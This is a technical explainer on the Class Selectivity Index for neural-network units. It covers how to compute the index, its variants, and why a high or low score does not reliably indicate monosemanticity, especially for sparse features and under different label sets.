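# The Class Selectivity Index as a measure of monosemanticity, and its limits for sparse features

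## Units, classes and monosemanticity

The Class Selectivity Index (CSI) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more strongly a unit of a neural network responds to one class of inputs than to the others. It compares the unit's average response to the class that activates it most with its average response to the remaining classes. A unit with the same average response to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea from neuroscience for deep learning, where researchers have used it mainly on image classifiers.

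A high Class Selectivity Index does not reliably show that a unit represents a single thing, though some readers interpret it that way. This inference is especially risky for features that occur in few inputs, because averaging over a whole class can lower or raise the unit's score, depending on what else the unit does.

### Units, activations and labels

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using learned weights, adds a constant to each sum and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one output coordinate of the weighted sum, and its activation as the value it takes for a given input. Work on selectivity usually measures activation after the nonlinear function instead, as Leavitt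 and Morcos (2020) do in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activations are therefore never negative, and a unit is off when its activation is zero.

A convolutional layer in an image network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map or channel. Morcos and colleagues average over each grid, so that an image gives one number per map. They use "unit" for both a feature map and a single neuron in a fully connected layer.

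The index also needs a labelled evaluation set, which is a collection of inputs that people have sorted into classes, preferably inputs the network did not see in training. Morcos and colleagues used the test images of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Averaging a unit's activation over all images with one label gives a class-conditional mean, so CIFAR-10 yields ten means per unit, and the index uses only these means. The labels also cover only a fixed set of categories. CIFAR-10 has a label for trucks but none for wheels, blue sky or photographs taken at dusk, although a unit may well respond to any of these.

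### One feature or several

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature of the input, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) adopt these working definitions in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. "Feature" is harder to define, because it covers things as different as curves, dog snouts and references to a particular famous person. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as, roughly, a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron. They warned against settling on any definition too early.

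Polysemantic units are easy to find. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

In other cases, whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends on how finely one defines features. Dravid and colleagues note that a unit that fires for cats and dogs is monosemantic if the relevant feature is "mammal" but polysemantic if the features are individual species. Similarly, neuroscientists once reported a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in a human patient, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The neuron could be interpreted as responding to two people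 or to one sitcom.

Researchers can judge monosemanticity without class labels. For vision models, Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron, with heatmaps of where it fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. A texture with no easy name counted as a feature. The share of neurons that passed fell when GPT-5.4 was given more images, so the result depends partly on how many images are used.

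### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction (a pattern of activation across many units) rather than its own unit. A layer with *d* units has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than *d* features, some of their directions must overlap.

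Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with two units that represent three features, the colours red, green and blue. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three colours are evenly spaced around a circle. (The example allows negative activations.) A mixture is the weighted sum of its colours. The second unit's activation rises with green and falls with blue, so that unit alone doesn't separate the two colours. Some different mixtures also produce the same activations. A dark red with one third of full red and nothing else gives (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. But if at most two of the three colours are ever present together, every pair of activations has only one possible reading. The scheme works because the features are seldom all active at once.

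Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements through training. Their toy model compressed a list of feature values into a narrower layer and then reconstructed the list. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, a layer of width two and features that were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were usually zero, it represented more of them, but an active feature then made others look slightly active, an effect called interference. Adding a negative constant and then applying a ReLU removed much of this interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved, for a simpler version in which features are either on or off, that well-spread directions make it possible to recover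 exactly which features are active from a layer of *d* units. The guarantee covers every combination of up to roughly √*d* active features, and almost all random combinations of up to about *d*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of features.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Superposition also doesn't account for every polysemantic unit. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron that must help predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Exactly one of four equally likely features is present at a time, and each indicates a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap. The same team also trained networks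 with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still did not get cleanly interpretable neurons.

Researchers want a score for each unit because only some neurons match a feature cleanly. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neurons are rare in large language models. The language models studied by Dravid and colleagues each contain between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons, too many to sort by eye. New scores keep appearing. One in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a neuron's activation energy comes from one cluster of inputs.

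*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, since they are seldom active at the same time. A rare feature is therefore more likely than a common one to share its units with other features.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature, and neuroscientists have separate names for them. Lifetime sparseness is high when one unit responds to only a few of many inputs. Population sparseness is high when only a few of many units respond to one input. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with the same formula, applied either to one unit's responses across stimuli or to all units' responses to a single stimulus.

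The two measures of sparseness can give completely different results. If the same five units in a layer of 100 fire on every image and the other 95 never fire, the population is sparse because each image activates only 5% of the layer, but the five active units are not sparse because they respond to every image. Real coding schemes are less extreme, but *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of visual cortex, reports that the two measures are surprisingly poorly correlated for some of them.

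From here on, a sparse or rarely firing feature is one that is active on a small share of inputs (the lifetime sense). The toy model of Elhage and colleagues also defines sparsity this way, as the probability that a feature is zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead count how many features are active at once. Features are sparse in both senses when there are many of them and all are rare. For example, if 10,000 features each occur in one input out of 1,000, an average input contains ten of them.

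Both meanings apply to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first to undo superposition. Its encoder multiplies a layer's activations by learned weights and applies a ReLU, which gives each of a large set of latents a non-negative activation. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total activation of the latents, so that only a few are active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They found the latents more monosemantic than the neurons. The penalty acts on each input separately, but in a large dictionary it also makes the typical latent fire rarely. If 20 of 4,096 latents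 are active on an average input, the average latent is active on about one input in 200. Since a latent has an activation for every input, anyone with labels can compute its CSI as they would for an ordinary unit, but the latent is usually inactive on almost all inputs.

### From monkey cortex to image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues say that selectivity indices from neuroscience inspired the Class Selectivity Index, and they cite three animal studies. Those indices come from an older tradition of recording single neurons' responses to a relevant set of stimuli, which Leavitt and Morcos describe as the standard first approach to understanding a nervous system.

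De Valois, Yund and Hepler (1982), in *The orientation and direction selectivity of cells in macaque visual cortex*, measured how selectively single cells respond to a stimulus's orientation and direction of movement. Ten years later Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, recorded from 216 neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey's cortex, where many cells respond to movement in a particular direction. They found each neuron's preferred direction, then showed the monkey fields of dots in which a varying share moved together, either in that direction or the opposite one. The monkey had to report the direction while an electrode recorded the cell. Most of the neurons were about as sensitive to weak motion as the monkey itself, which helps explain why single cells looked like promising objects of study.

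The third study, by Freedman and Assad in 2006, examined how experience shapes the way neurons represent visual categories in parietal cortex, which lies outside the visual cortex proper. The use of categories brings the experiments closer to class labels. *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* describes a task of this kind, in which two monkeys learned to sort all 360 degrees of motion direction into two halves along an arbitrary boundary. A neuron whose responses follow such a boundary encodes a learned distinction that the experimenters invented.

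Britten and colleagues matched the stimulus to each cell and compared the cell's response to its preferred direction with its response to one opposite direction. In deep learning, the CSI compares a unit's response to its best class with its average response to all the other classes, whichever classes the data set has. Physiologists may also measure responses above background, as *Functional properties of neurons in middle temporal visual area* does for 168 units in MT. Morcos and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract background, so a low, steady response to everything counts in full.

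### A class is only one kind of feature

Leavitt and Morcos treat selectivity for a class and selectivity for the orientation of an edge as two kinds of feature selectivity, with edge orientation being far less abstract. The CSI measures only class selectivity. A unit tuned to vertical edges, like the cells that De Valois and colleagues studied, may respond about equally to every class in a set of photographs. It would then score near 0 even though it responds to one coherent feature. A wheel detector tested on CIFAR-10, which has separate classes for automobiles and trucks, would score lower because two classes contain wheels.

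The index can also give a high score to a unit that responds to more than one thing. Suppose a data set has a class of lighthouses and no other class with seaside pictures. A unit that fires on lamp rooms and, for unrelated reasons, on surf could score close to 1, because both would appear only under the lighthouse label.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wrote that a class can count as a highly abstract feature, so their results might extend to feature selectivity, but added that "we do not examine feature selectivity in this work". In their closing discussion, they again cautioned that without measuring feature selectivity, they could not say whether their findings about class-selective units would hold for units selective for other features.

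## How to compute the index

The Class Selectivity Index requires a trained network, a set of labelled images and some simple arithmetic. Morcos and colleagues gave the formula, and Leavitt and Morcos later spelled out the steps that lead up to it. For a single unit, the procedure is:

1. Choose a labelled evaluation set that the network did not see in training.
2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activations after the nonlinearity.
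3. If the unit is a feature map, average its activations over all positions, so that each image gives one number.
4. Average these numbers within each class to get the class-conditional means.
5. Find the largest class-conditional mean, μ_max.
6. Average the class-conditional means of the remaining classes to get μ_−max.
7. Compute CSI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max).

One pass over the data is enough to compute the index for all units, because the calculation needs only a running total and a count for each unit and class.

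The images should be new to the network. Networks can memorise their training images, so a unit's average activations on those images may reflect memorised labels and tell us little about how it responds to other images. Leavitt and Morcos also leave out the output layer, since a classifier's output units are class-selective by definition.

The nonlinearity has to come before averaging. Suppose a unit's weighted sums at two positions are −3 and 1. A ReLU turns them into 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Averaging first gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the unit looks inactive even though it fired at one position.

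### A worked example

In this example, a feature map has four positions, and the evaluation set has four images from each of five classes (horse, deer, dog, truck and ship). On the first horse image, the activations after the ReLU are 0, 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4, which average 1.1. The other three horse images average 1.5, 0.9 and 1.3, so the class-conditional mean for horses is (1.1 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.3) / 4 = 1.2. The same calculation gives 0.5 for deer, 0.3 for dogs, and 0.1 each for trucks and ships.

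Horses have the largest mean, so μ_max is 1.2. The other four means average (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25, which is μ_−max. The score is therefore (1.2 − 0.25) / (1.2 + 0.25) = 0.95 / 1.45, or about 0.66. Storing the name of the best class with the score is useful because the score alone doesn't identify it.

### The index as a ratio

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by μ_−max leaves only one quantity, the ratio r = μ_max / μ_−max:

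CSI = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

In the example, r is 1.2 / 0.25 = 4.8, and 3.8 / 5.8 again gives 0.66. Other ratios give these scores:

| Best class relative to the rest (r) | CSI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.98 |

The scale is compressed at the top. Raising r from 1 to 3 adds 0.50 to the score, while raising it from 19 to 99 adds only 0.08. Units that score 0.90 and 0.98 therefore look similar, even though r is about five times as large for the second.

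Published scores are easier to interpret when converted back to a ratio of responses, r = (1 + CSI) / (1 − CSI). Leavitt and Morcos report an average score of 0.35 for ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A unit with that score responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its best class as to the others on average. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), which calls the index CCMAS, reports a top score of 0.94, or a ratio of about 32, among the hidden units of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

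The score depends only on the ratio of the two means, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, and a unit with small activations can score as high as one with large activations. Adding a constant to every activation does change the score. If every activation in the worked example were higher by 1, the two means would be 2.2 and 1.25, and the score would fall from 0.66 to 0.28.

### Dead units and the constant ε

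A dead unit has a mean of zero for every class, so the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Morcos and colleagues give such units a score of 0. Leavitt and Morcos get the same result by adding a small constant, ε = 10⁻⁷, to the denominator:

CSI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max + ε)

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, use the same formula with ε = 10⁻⁶.

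For most live units, the constant ε makes no practical difference. In the worked example, an ε of 10⁻⁷ changes the score only around the eighth decimal place. It matters when the means are about as small as ε, which can happen with rarely firing features. A unit that responds to a single class, with a mean of 10⁻⁶ for that class, should score 1, but it scores 0.91 if ε is 10⁻⁷ and 0.50 if ε is 10⁻⁶.

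A score of 0 can come from a dead unit or from a live one that responds equally to every class, so it is best to count dead units separately before averaging scores over a layer.

### Averaging over positions

Taking the maximum of a feature map instead of averaging over its positions can completely change the score. The average depends on both how strong the response is and how much of the image it covers, while the maximum depends only on the strongest response.

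Suppose a feature map has 7 × 7 = 49 positions, and its activation is 2 wherever there is grass and 0 elsewhere. Grass covers 40 positions in each picture of a cow and 4 in each of the other pictures. The average activations are 1.63 and 0.16, so their ratio r is 10 and the index is 0.82. If we take the maximum over positions instead of the average, every picture gives 2 and the index is 0.

Using the maximum can also give a higher score than using the average. Suppose a second unit has an activation of 5 at one position in every image of its best class, and an activation of 1 at five positions in every other image. The average is 5/49 in both cases, so the score is 0. The maximum is 5 for the best class and 1 for the others, so the score is 0.67.

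The maximum is arguably better for small objects, because averaging dilutes a strong response at a few positions. However, scores based on the maximum are not comparable with those of Morcos and colleagues.

### Averaging the remaining classes

Step 6 gives each remaining class the same weight. You could instead average over all the images outside the best class, which gives larger classes more weight. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* describes the comparison value as "the mean of all other activations", which suggests it uses this second method.

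The two methods agree if every class has the same number of images, as in the Tiny ImageNet test set that Leavitt and Morcos used, with 50 images per class. They can differ considerably when class sizes are unequal. Suppose the class means in the worked example stay the same, but the evaluation set now has 700 images of deer and 100 of each other class. Pooling the images gives

μ_−max = (700 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.40,

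and the score drops from 0.66 to 0.50. If trucks had the 700 images instead, μ_−max would be 0.16 and the score would rise to 0.76. Averaging by class gives 0.66 in both cases.

Averaging by class is the better default because the score then doesn't depend on how many images each class has. But a class with three images counts as much as one with 700, even though the mean of three images is much less reliable.

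### Test set or minibatch

Leavitt and Morcos's main experiments added the index to the quantity that the network minimises during training, which they could do because the index is differentiable. They therefore computed it on every minibatch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step. For the results they reported, they computed it on the whole test set.

Small samples tend to raise the score, because μ_max is the largest of many noisy averages. With unlimited data, a unit that has an activation of 1 on a random half of all images, regardless of class, and 0 on the rest would score 0. The minibatches for ResNet18 contained 4,096 images, or about 20 for each of the 200 classes. In a sample of that size, chance would typically raise the highest class mean to about 0.80 while the others averaged 0.50, giving a score of about 0.23. With 50 images per class, the score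 would be about 0.16. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, it would be about 0.03.

If memory limits require working in batches, the class means should be combined across batches before the formula is applied. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) did this for the ImageNet validation set, using batches of 1,024 images. Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, a shuffled batch of that size has about one image per class, and more than a third of the classes are missing. Computing a score for each batch and averaging the scores would keep most of the upward bias.

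### Why activations must not be negative

The index is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative, because μ_−max then lies between 0 and μ_max. Ranadive and colleagues state this assumption and note that they take activations after a ReLU.

The formula breaks down when mean activations are negative. If μ_max is 0.2 and μ_−max is −0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. If μ_−max falls to −0.19, the score rises to 39, and at −0.3 it is −5. The gap between the best class and the rest grows each time, but the score rises sharply and then turns negative because the denominator passes through zero.

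This problem affects many modern networks. Transformers often use the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth relative of the ReLU whose output can be as low as about −0.17. If a GELU unit is slightly negative on most images but clearly positive on one class, its score can exceed 1. Computing the index for GELU units therefore requires changing either the activations or the formula.

In two experiments where activations could be negative, Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the lowest activation from every activation, so that the new minimum was zero. One experiment used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. The other scored weighted sums of units rather than single units.

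The weakness of this method is that the score depends on a single extreme value, the unit's lowest activation. With the earlier means of 0.2 and −0.1, if the lowest activation is −0.17, the shifted means are 0.37 and 0.07, and the score is 0.68. If one unusual image drives a leaky ReLU unit down to −2, the shifted means are 2.2 and 1.9, and the score is 0.07. Setting negative activations to zero avoids this sensitivity but discards any information in the negative values.

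### Two variants of the formula

Zhang and colleagues changed the formula instead. They measured selectivity in two kinds of image network, including GELU layers in a vision transformer, with

(μ_max − μ) / (|μ_max| + |μ| + ε),

where μ is the mean over all classes, including the best one, and ε is 10⁻⁶.

Including the best class in μ lowers the highest possible score for non-negative activations. If a unit responds to only one of C classes, μ is μ_max / C and the score is (C − 1) / (C + 1). That is 0.67 for five classes, 0.82 for ten and 0.998 for a thousand. Including the best class hardly matters on ImageNet, which Zhang and colleagues used, but it matters a lot for data sets with few classes.

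The absolute values prevent scores above 1, but they also make the score practically 1 whenever μ_max is positive and μ is negative, because the numerator and denominator then differ only by ε. Means of 0.2 and −0.04 give this score, and so do means of 0.001 and −0.001. A GELU unit with almost no preference between classes can therefore get a nearly perfect score, so it is important to look at the means themselves for such units.

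Deshpande (2026), in *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, proposed another variant, the Receptor Selectivity Index, for a model that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. The inputs are tokens instead of images, and the classes are types of name. The index is

(largest class mean − smallest class mean) / largest class mean,

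or 0 if the largest class mean is 10⁻⁶ or less. Deshpande applied it to ReLU units.

This formula compares the best class with the worst class, not with the average of the others. A unit that is silent for one class scores 1 even if it responds equally to all the rest. A score near 1 requires only a strong response to at least one class and near silence for at least one other, although Deshpande describes such scores as "extreme specialization". This requirement is easier to meet when there are many classes, because a unit is more likely to be silent for at least one of them.

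The following table applies the three formulas to four units, each with five class means, ignoring ε. The first row is the worked example.

| Class means | CSI | Zhang and colleagues | Deshpande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

All three formulas use only class means, so none directly accounts for coverage, the share of a class's inputs on which the unit is active.

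### A different index with the same name

*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) also defines a "class selectivity index", but that index is based on how many classes appear among the images that activate a unit most strongly. It doesn't use class-conditional means.

The calculation starts with the N image crops that produce the highest activations. Each crop has a weight, which is its activation divided by the unit's highest activation on any image. A class's share is the total weight of its crops divided by the total weight of all N crops. M is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to at least a chosen threshold, and the index is

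γ = (N − M) / (N − 1).

It is 1 if one class is enough to reach the threshold, and 0 if it takes N different classes.

Suppose a unit's top ten crops include six ladybirds with weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, three strawberries with weights of 0.7 each, and one mushroom with a weight of 0.7. The weights add up to 8.0, so ladybirds have a share of 5.2 / 8.0 = 0.65, strawberries about 0.26 and mushrooms about 0.09. With a threshold of 1, all three classes are needed, so M is 3 and γ is 7/9, or 0.78. With a threshold of 0.9, ladybirds and strawberries are enough, so γ is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.6, ladybirds alone are enough, so γ is 1.

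Rafegas and colleagues used 100 crops and a threshold of 1 for VGG-M, a network trained on ImageNet. At that threshold the weights no longer matter, because M is the number of different labels among the top crops. In the last convolutional layer, more than half the units scored above 0.6, which the researchers equate with fewer than 40 classes. They describe this as very selective for a data set with a thousand classes. The same settings would be almost useless on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. M could never exceed 10, so every unit would score at least 90/99, or 0.91.

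The two indices can also give very different scores to the same unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 on every ladybird image in ImageNet and 1 on every other image. The training set has roughly 1,200 images per class, so ladybirds fill all of the top 100 places and γ is 1. The CSI is only 0.33, because the best class mean is twice the average of the others. The same score also has a different meaning on each index. A CSI of 0.6 corresponds to a fourfold difference in average response, while 0.6 on the index of Rafegas and colleagues corresponds to about 40 classes among the top 100 crops.

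## What raises and lowers the score

The Class Selectivity Index rises when a unit's mean activation for its best class grows or its average activation for the other classes shrinks. Changes that affect neither number don't change the score, even though some of them matter a great deal for whether the unit is monosemantic.

The score does not depend on which other classes the unit responds to. The unit in the worked example had a mean of 1.2 for horses and smaller means for deer, dogs, trucks and ships, and it scored 0.66. Suppose a second unit has a mean of 1.2 for horses, 1.0 for deer and 0 for the rest, and a third has 1.2 for horses, 1.0 for ships and 0 for the rest. The four lower means average 0.25 for each unit, so all three score 0.66, even though the second might well detect long, thin legs and the third probably responds to two unrelated things.

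The spread of responses within a class doesn't affect the score either. The activations for the four horse images were 1.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.3. If they were 0, 0, 0 and 4.8 instead, the mean would still be 1.2 and the score still 0.66, even though the unit would respond to only one of the four horses. This pattern is common for features that rarely fire.

*Intraclass clustering* (2021) tests whether networks trained on broad classes also learn to tell apart the narrower classes inside them. Its measure does take spread into account, because it divides the difference between two means by the sum of the two standard deviations. If the horse unit's activations on all other images have a standard deviation of 0.2, the steady version of the unit gets 0.95 / (0.22 + 0.2), or about 2.2, and the erratic version gets 0.95 / (2.08 + 0.2), or about 0.4.

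Another weakness, which Morcos and colleagues pointed out when they introduced the index, is that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low score. For example, a unit's mean activations for ten classes might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0. If its activation hardly varies within a class, you could name the class of any image from this one unit, yet its score is only (1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.33. A unit that fires for one class and is silent for the other nine scores 1, although its activation doesn't distinguish between those nine. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which captures the information in units of the first kind.

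### A unit that responds to several classes

How far does the score fall when a unit responds to more than one class? The simplest case is a unit with the same mean, *a*, for *k* of the *C* classes and a mean of 0 for the rest. One of the *k* classes serves as the best class, so μ_max = *a*. The remaining *C* − 1 classes include *k* − 1 with a mean of *a*, so

μ_−max = *a*(*k* − 1) / (*C* − 1).

Putting both into the formula, cancelling *a* and multiplying top and bottom by *C* − 1 gives

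CSI = [(*C* − 1) − (*k* − 1)] / [(*C* − 1) + (*k* − 1)] = (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2).

The score is 1 for *k* = 1 and 0 for *k* = *C*, as it should be. In between, it depends heavily on the number of classes:

| Classes the unit responds to (k) | 10 classes | 200 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
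| 100 | – | 0.34 | 0.82 |

If a unit responds equally to two of *C* classes and not at all to the rest, the formula simplifies to 1 − 2/*C*. On a data set the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, this gives 0.998, so the score barely distinguishes a unit that serves two unrelated classes from a perfectly selective one. A faint response to every other class lowers the score more than a strong response to a second class. A unit that responds to the other 999 classes at 1% of the strength of its best class scores 0.98, which is ten times as far below 1.

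The meaning of any fixed cut-off for "selective" also depends on the number of classes in the label set. A unit can score at least 0.9 while responding equally to as many as 53 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes or 11 of Tiny ImageNet's 200. On CIFAR-10, it can respond to only one class. This matters in practice because many units respond strongly to a broad range of classes. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues found that only 20% of units drew their 100 strongest image crops from fewer than 20 classes. A unit that responded equally to 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have a CSI of 0.96.

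Scores from different label sets can't be compared, even when the units do the same thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images optimised to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no sign of a feature shared by cats and cars. Suppose the neuron responds equally to five ImageNet classes of cat and ten of car, and to no others. It would score 985 / 1,013, or 0.97. On CIFAR-10, which has one class for cats and one for automobiles, the same behaviour would score 0.80. Leavitt and Morcos, who used both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, largely avoid this problem by comparing networks trained on the same data.

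A score is easier to carry from one label set to another as an equivalent number of classes. Solving the formula for *k* gives

*k* = [*C*(1 − CSI) + 2 CSI] / (1 + CSI).

Leavitt and Morcos report an average of 0.35 for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which is the score of a unit that responds equally to about 97 of the 200 classes and not at all to the rest. A unit that responds most to one class and has a strong background response to all the others can have the same score, so the average doesn't show that the typical unit responds equally to 97 classes.

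### One feature or several, high score or low

The score thus follows the number of classes that activate a unit, while monosemanticity concerns the number of features. The two can come apart in both directions. These four imaginary units respond equally to the classes listed, out of a thousand, and to nothing else:

| Unit | What activates it | Classes | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic, high score | A striped coat that only zebras have | 1 | 1 |
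| Polysemantic, high score | Digital clocks and cauliflowers | 2 | 0.998 |
| Monosemantic, low score | A woven texture | 500 | 0.33 |
| Polysemantic, low score | Grass and lettering | 500 | 0.33 |

Monosemantic units with low scores are easy to find in real networks. Olah and colleagues studied units in an early layer of Inception v1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When they rotated an image that activated one unit, it gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started. They also worked out the curve-detection method from the network's weights, rebuilt it by hand and got similar behaviour. This is about as strong as evidence for monosemantic units gets. Yet these units should score close to 0, because curves appear in pictures of nearly everything.

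Even a very visually distinctive class may depend on shared features. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked for the neurons most relevant to strawberries in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet (Inception v1). The top four responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and roughly triangular natural objects. Each neuron has a plausible single description, but none is specific to strawberries. A search for units with high scores would probably miss all four.

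A wheel detector scores 0.92 if 40 of the thousand classes show wheels. The clock-and-cauliflower unit, which is polysemantic, scores higher, so ranking units by CSI would put it ahead of the wheel detector.

The list of classes isn't a reliable guide to the number of features either. Alsallakh and colleagues found neurons that respond strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals. They concluded that these neurons detect a pose common to both groups, although the response looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. With 40 vehicle classes and 220 mammal classes, such a neuron would score 0.59 if it responded to them all equally. It would score the same if it detected one feature in vehicles and a different one in mammals.

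### Broad features and narrow labels

A unit can score lower solely because a dataset divides what it responds to into more classes. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. ImageNet has a separate class for each of about 120 dog breeds, so if the unit responded equally to every breed and to nothing else, it would score 880 / 1,118, or 0.79. On CIFAR-10, where all dogs share one label, it would score 1.

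One way to deal with this is to merge classes by giving all their images the same broader label, then recompute the class means and the index. ImageNet makes this fairly easy because its classes come from WordNet, a database of English nouns arranged from general to specific. Every dog breed sits below "dog", which sits below "mammal" and "animal".

Suppose the dog unit has a mean of 1 for every breed and a background response of 0.1 to everything else. ImageNet has roughly 220 classes of mammal and 400 of animal, counting the dogs. With equal numbers of images per class, merging changes the score as follows:

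| Labels | Best class mean | Average of the others | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every breed separate | 1 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| All dogs merged | 1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| All mammals merged | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| All animals merged | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The score peaks at "dog", the level that matches what the unit detects. Other breeds raise the comparison value at narrower levels, and cats and whales lower the best class's mean activation at broader ones. If the unit has no background response, the peak disappears and the score stays at 1 from "dog" upward, because the merged class is the only active one. Coverage would still reveal the mismatch, since the unit would be active on only 30% of the animal images.

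Merging classes can also reverse the order of two units. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. The flowers superclass contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. On the 100 classes, a unit that responds equally to all five flowers and to nothing else scores 95 / 103, or 0.92, while a unit that responds equally to only orchids and buses scores 0.98. On the 20 superclasses, the flower unit rises to 1 and the orchid-and-bus unit falls to 0.90. It seems sensible to compute both scores where a hierarchy exists, because merging should raise the score of a unit with one broad feature and lower the score of a unit with two unrelated features.

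This only works if the hierarchy matches distinctions that the network makes, and there is decent evidence that WordNet often does. Alsallakh and colleagues found that more than 98% of the mistakes made by several ImageNet classifiers confused two natural objects or two artefacts, rather than one with the other, although nobody had given the networks the hierarchy. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) merged ImageNet classes into WordNet superclasses and into random superclasses of the same size. Networks recognised the WordNet superclasses much more accurately than the random ones. Early in training, accuracy on the WordNet superclasses also rose faster, relative to its final level, than accuracy on the original classes or the random superclasses.

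WordNet sorts things by meaning, but many visual features cut across meanings. Alsallakh and colleagues found no neuron that clearly separated "devices" from everything else, presumably because devices look so different from one another. They also found that neurons for colours and some textures respond to classes scattered across the whole hierarchy. Merging classes along WordNet's branches therefore won't give a detector for red things a high score unless nearly all the classes are merged.

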